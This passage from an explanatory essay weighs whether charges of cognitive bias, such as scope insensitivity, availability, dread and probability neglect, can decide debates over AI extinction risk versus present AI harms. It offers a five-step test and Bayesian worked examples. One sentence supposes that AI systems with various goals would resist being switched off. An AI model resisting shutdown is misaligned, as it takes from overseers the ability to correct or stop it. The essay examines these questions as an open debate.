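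The number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, few of which concern rare events. A test of only rare events would work much faster. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens. If the forecasts were right, the chance of that result would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. Such a test could expose someone who habitually exaggerates small risks, but it could not show whether the habit affects that person's estimate for AI.

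### Arguments about evidence, urgency and money

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay relies mostly on an argument about how probabilities can be justified, rather than on psychology. They describe three ways to justify one. An insurer can use records of similar drivers. Astronomers can combine counts of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate how often a large one will cause a global catastrophe. Forecasters who lack both similar cases and a reliable theory have only their own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor say this is true of AI extinction. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

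Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against such estimates doesn't depend on forecasters being biased, although they call the estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers", which sounds like an accusation of bias. A reader of the essay replied in a comment that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase it.

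*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) responds to the public statement on extinction risk by comparing the urgency of extinction from AI with that of a continuing pandemic, the threat of nuclear war over Ukraine, and climate change. It also argues that if the executives who signed the statement really thought their current or next systems might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres. This argument challenges how seriously the signatories take their own warning, and it does not depend on people misjudging risk.

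In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna list harms that AI already causes, such as wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, and describe its power to wipe out humanity as imagined. In an interview reported by GeekWire, Bender also says the term "artificial intelligence" makes software sound more like a person, and so more capable, than it is. If that is right, the name could encourage both hype and fear. However, Hou and colleagues found that describing AI in human terms made little or no difference to people's views.

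Several critics say that some people benefit from spreading fear of AI. According to Religion News Service, Bender and Hanna write in *The AI Con* that many people who warn of extinction have built their careers on AI, and that some are running a con. Horgan's *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School* compares the heads of AI companies to mobsters who run a protection racket, because they warn of a danger and then offer to protect people from it. The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* begins its explanation with the incentives that some developers and scientists have to create fear. Grba's *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) attributes bold claims about AI to vague theories, the worldviews of people with a stake in the field, and opportunism.

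A financial interest is a good reason to check a claim, as it was with the bird study that Exxon paid for, but it does not show that the claim is false or that the speaker has misjudged a probability. Someone who deliberately exaggerates a danger to attract investors is dishonest, but may still have judged the risk correctly. Companies can also have a financial interest in reassuring people, since they gain when customers think AI is safe.

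### A reply based on the cost of mistakes

Price and Connelly answer the *Nature* editorial by arguing that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. They do not try to show that AI will cause a catastrophe. Their two examples come from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency departments test many healthy people with chest pain, because missing a heart attack is worse than doing an unnecessary test. Courts acquit some guilty people, because convicting an innocent person is worse. Price and Connelly think ignoring a real risk of extinction would likewise be much worse than investigating one that turns out not to exist.

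This argument does not neglect probability, because it accepts that a low enough probability would justify ignoring the risk. Its very rough upper limit on acceptable risk is commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights. Among eight billion people, a 1-in-10-million chance of extinction has an expected toll of 800 lives. But the argument does not define what would count as a flight. If each new AI model counted as one, and companies released 1,000 a year, the yearly risk could reach about 1 in 10,000, for an expected toll of 800,000 lives.

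The argument is also hard to apply if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can estimate the probability. It is a good reason to study the risk before dismissing it, but it doesn't help decide how much money to move from other work to that study. Price and Connelly both hold or have held senior roles at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, so a critic who distrusts AI companies because of their interests should be somewhat cautious about this argument too.

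The table compares the ways writers use the four tendencies.

| Tendency | Used against present-harms priorities | Used against catastrophe priorities | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope insensitivity | Extinction feels little worse than a much smaller disaster | No clear example | Yudkowsky; Davies and Roy-Stang |
| Availability heuristic | Nobody remembers an extinction, so people underestimate its likelihood | Films and repeated headlines make a takeover seem likely | Against present-harms priorities: Yudkowsky; Davies and Roy-Stang. Against catastrophe priorities: Mittelstadt and Wachter; Davies and Roy-Stang |
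| Dread risk | No clear example | Frightening language pushes people towards extreme measures | *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*; less directly, the *Nature* editorial |
| Probability neglect | No clear example | An infinite loss makes the size of the probability irrelevant | Narayanan and Kapoor, about a form of calculation and not about fear |

### Five steps

An accusation of bias has to do more than name a tendency that could explain a belief. It has to show five things:

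1. The tendency exists.
2. It shaped this person's belief.
3. It pushes beliefs in the direction the critic alleges.
4. A defensible standard marks the resulting belief as an error.
5. The person has no independent reasons that support the belief.

Suppose Maria runs a charity that spends its whole AI budget on helping people wrongly rejected by hiring software. A critic accuses her of scope insensitivity, saying she gives nothing to prevent an AI takeover because she cannot grasp the difference between thousands of victims and billions.

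Experiments on birds, refugees and extinction support the first step. The second is much harder to support, because a result for a group does not show how Maria decided. The critic could ask her how she would divide the budget if a takeover would kill ten thousand people, ten million or everyone, with the same probability each time. If her answers barely changed, that would be some direct evidence for the accusation.

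The claimed direction of the bias is probably right. Scope insensitivity reduces concern about any large group, including a million rejected applicants, but reduces concern about eight billion deaths more. If concern grows as the number of deaths raised to the power 0.3, eight billion deaths feel about 15 times as bad as one million, although the number is 8,000 times as large.

Judged by expected value, the fourth step depends on how likely Maria thinks a takeover is and how much her money could reduce the risk. If she puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 100 million, the expected loss is 80 lives, and neglecting the risk may not be a mistake. If she accepts a 5% chance and thinks her charity could reduce it substantially, her choice is much harder to defend.

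Even then, she may have other reasons, such as believing that people who are certain to suffer have a stronger claim to help than people who might, or that a small charity should do work whose results it can check. The accusation succeeds only if these reasons are unsound or she does not really hold them.

Suppose Daniel leaves his job to work on preventing an AI takeover, and a critic says Daniel has seen too many films about killer robots.

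The availability heuristic exists, but the evidence that films about AI change people's estimates of extinction risk is much weaker. It is also unclear whether films shaped Daniel's belief, because most people who disagree with him have seen them too. The critic would need some sign that he relies on films, such as a forecast that follows a film's plot and leaves out less dramatic dangers.

The direction of the bias is also uncertain, because a film can make a takeover easy to imagine but can also make the idea seem silly or suggest that a hero will stop the machines in time. The fourth step is also a problem for critics who think no meaningful probability can be assigned to human extinction from AI. They can call Daniel's 10% estimate unjustified, but calling it too high requires some idea of the right figure.

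Daniel may also have reasons unrelated to films. He may think that systems with many different goals would resist being switched off, or he may have changed his mind after the attack on Hugging Face. A critic can dispute both reasons, but only by arguing about how AI systems behave.

The accusation against Maria is better supported than the one against Daniel, because research supports both the tendency and its direction. Neither accusation succeeds without evidence about the individual. A better accusation against Daniel would use Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about group pressure. It would be reasonable to suspect group pressure if he had put the risk at 1% before he joined a community of worried researchers and at 20% a year later, but could not name an argument that changed his mind.

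### The bias blind spot

Both accusations are easier to make than to accept. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross gave one reason in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), which reported that people think they are less prone to various biases than others are. In one study, people who had rated themselves as better than average read that this is a common tendency, and most still insisted that their ratings had been accurate or even too modest.

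People may look for bias in their own thoughts and find none, because much of it operates without their noticing. Yudkowsky cites experiments in which an irrelevant number changed people's answers, though they typically denied its influence. Daniel's sincere denial that films affected him is therefore weak evidence, as is Maria's confidence that she understands large numbers.

Critics of existential-risk forecasts have the same blind spot as Yudkowsky. He lists many reasons people might fail to act on existential risks, but gives no matching list of reasons people like him might exaggerate them. Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons forecasters might overestimate the risk from AI, then mention in a footnote that there are also reasons they might underestimate it, which they find less persuasive and do not discuss. They argue that people who want governments to restrict freedom have the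 burden of proof. That is a reasonable view of who should have to justify a policy, but listing errors in only one direction cannot show whether an estimate is too high overall.

Yudkowsky warns that someone who learns about overconfidence may use it only to dismiss opponents, and so become slower to change their mind than before. Davies and Roy-Stang recommend "considering the opposite" as a remedy. In one experiment, training people to think of reasons why an anchor was irrelevant reduced its influence, while other research found that just knowing about anchoring did not. Maria could write down the best reasons to fund work on catastrophe, and Daniel could write down the best reasons to leave it. Neither exercise guarantees a correct answer, but each requires them to look for evidence they would normally leave to the other side.

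### Where a belief comes from

A critic who passes the first four steps may still commit the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a claim because of its origin without examining the reasons for it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Dreams are a poor source of ideas about chemistry, but chemists accept the ring structure because of the evidence for it.

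Yudkowsky similarly advises critics to show that someone has made a factual mistake before accusing them of bias, because without one the psychology hardly matters. He imagines a novel about an asteroid that destroys civilization. A reviewer might reasonably call the book apocalyptic or naive, but only astronomy and the record of past impacts can show how likely such an impact is.

He thinks some accusations are more useful than others because they return the discussion to the facts. One example is the accusation that someone has committed the conjunction fallacy by judging a detailed story to be more likely than a simpler one that it includes. In 1982, professional forecasters considered a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union more likely when the question also mentioned a Russian invasion of Poland. A critic who suspects this mistake in a story about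 AI takeover has to name the details that make the story less likely, which lets other people check them in a way they can't check "You have watched too many films".

The origin of a belief matters when other people use the belief as evidence. Suppose Priya knows little about AI and thinks, from what she has read, that there is a 5% chance of serious danger. Her friend Tom is alarmed. She thinks there is a 90% chance he would be alarmed if the danger were real and a 30% chance if it were not. Because his alarm is three times as likely if the danger is real, it raises her estimate from 5% to about 14%. If she then learns that Tom gets alarmed about every new technology, whether or not it is dangerous, his alarm is no longer evidence, and her estimate should return to 5%, not fall to zero.

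The same reasoning applies to people who are not worried. Suppose Priya's colleague Sara is calm, and Priya thinks there is a 10% chance that Sara would be calm if the danger were real and a 70% chance if it were not. Sara's calm lowers Priya's estimate from 5% to about 0.7%. If Priya then learns that Sara is calm about everything, her estimate should return to 5%. Discrediting either reaction returns Priya's estimate to the level that the rest of her evidence supports.

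The best reply to both kinds of accusation is that evidence of bias can show that an unaided intuition deserves less trust, but not whether it is true. This applies both to the feeling that machines will kill everyone and to the feeling that the idea is absurd, and evidence of bias cannot show which is closer to the truth. If Tom also gives Priya an argument, she still has to assess it, even if he is excitable.

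### Dread as a judgement of value

The fourth step requires a standard for what counts as an error, and people disagree about which standard to apply to dread. Slovic argued in 1987 that the public's idea of risk is broader than experts' and includes legitimate concerns that experts' calculations usually leave out. On this view, some qualities that make people dread a hazard are also morally important.

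A surgeon who operates on a patient without consent does something wrong even if the operation will probably lengthen the patient's life. Someone may similarly object that a few AI companies are risking everyone's life without permission. That objection applies even to a 1-in-a-million risk, though it is more serious when the risk is higher. People may also object that they can't control the risk. A driver can slow down on an icy road, but a member of the public can do almost nothing to make an AI company's experiment safer.

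These values can make a death count for more without making it more likely. Suppose someone thinks a death from an imposed risk is ten times as bad as a death from a chosen one. For that person, a 1-in-100-million risk of extinction, which has an expected toll of 80 lives, is as bad as 800 expected deaths from chosen risks. An observer might think the person had exaggerated the probability tenfold, because that would affect their priorities in the same way. The observer could check by asking the person to estimate the probability separately.

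A value should also apply consistently. If someone demands consent for risks from AI but doesn't care about a factory that puts its neighbours in similar danger, fear may explain the demand better than principle does. The person could answer by pointing to a relevant difference, such as the neighbours' ability to sue the factory or move away.

People in the present-harms camp can also appeal to consent and control. Job applicants seldom agree to let a program judge them, and a woman in a deepfake has no control over who sees it. So these values do not by themselves favour either camp. Extinction, however, would leave nobody to appeal, sue or receive compensation, and a person who cares about consent may reasonably give it extra weight for that reason. How much extra weight to give it is a moral question that cannot be settled by surveying people's dread or counting expected deaths.
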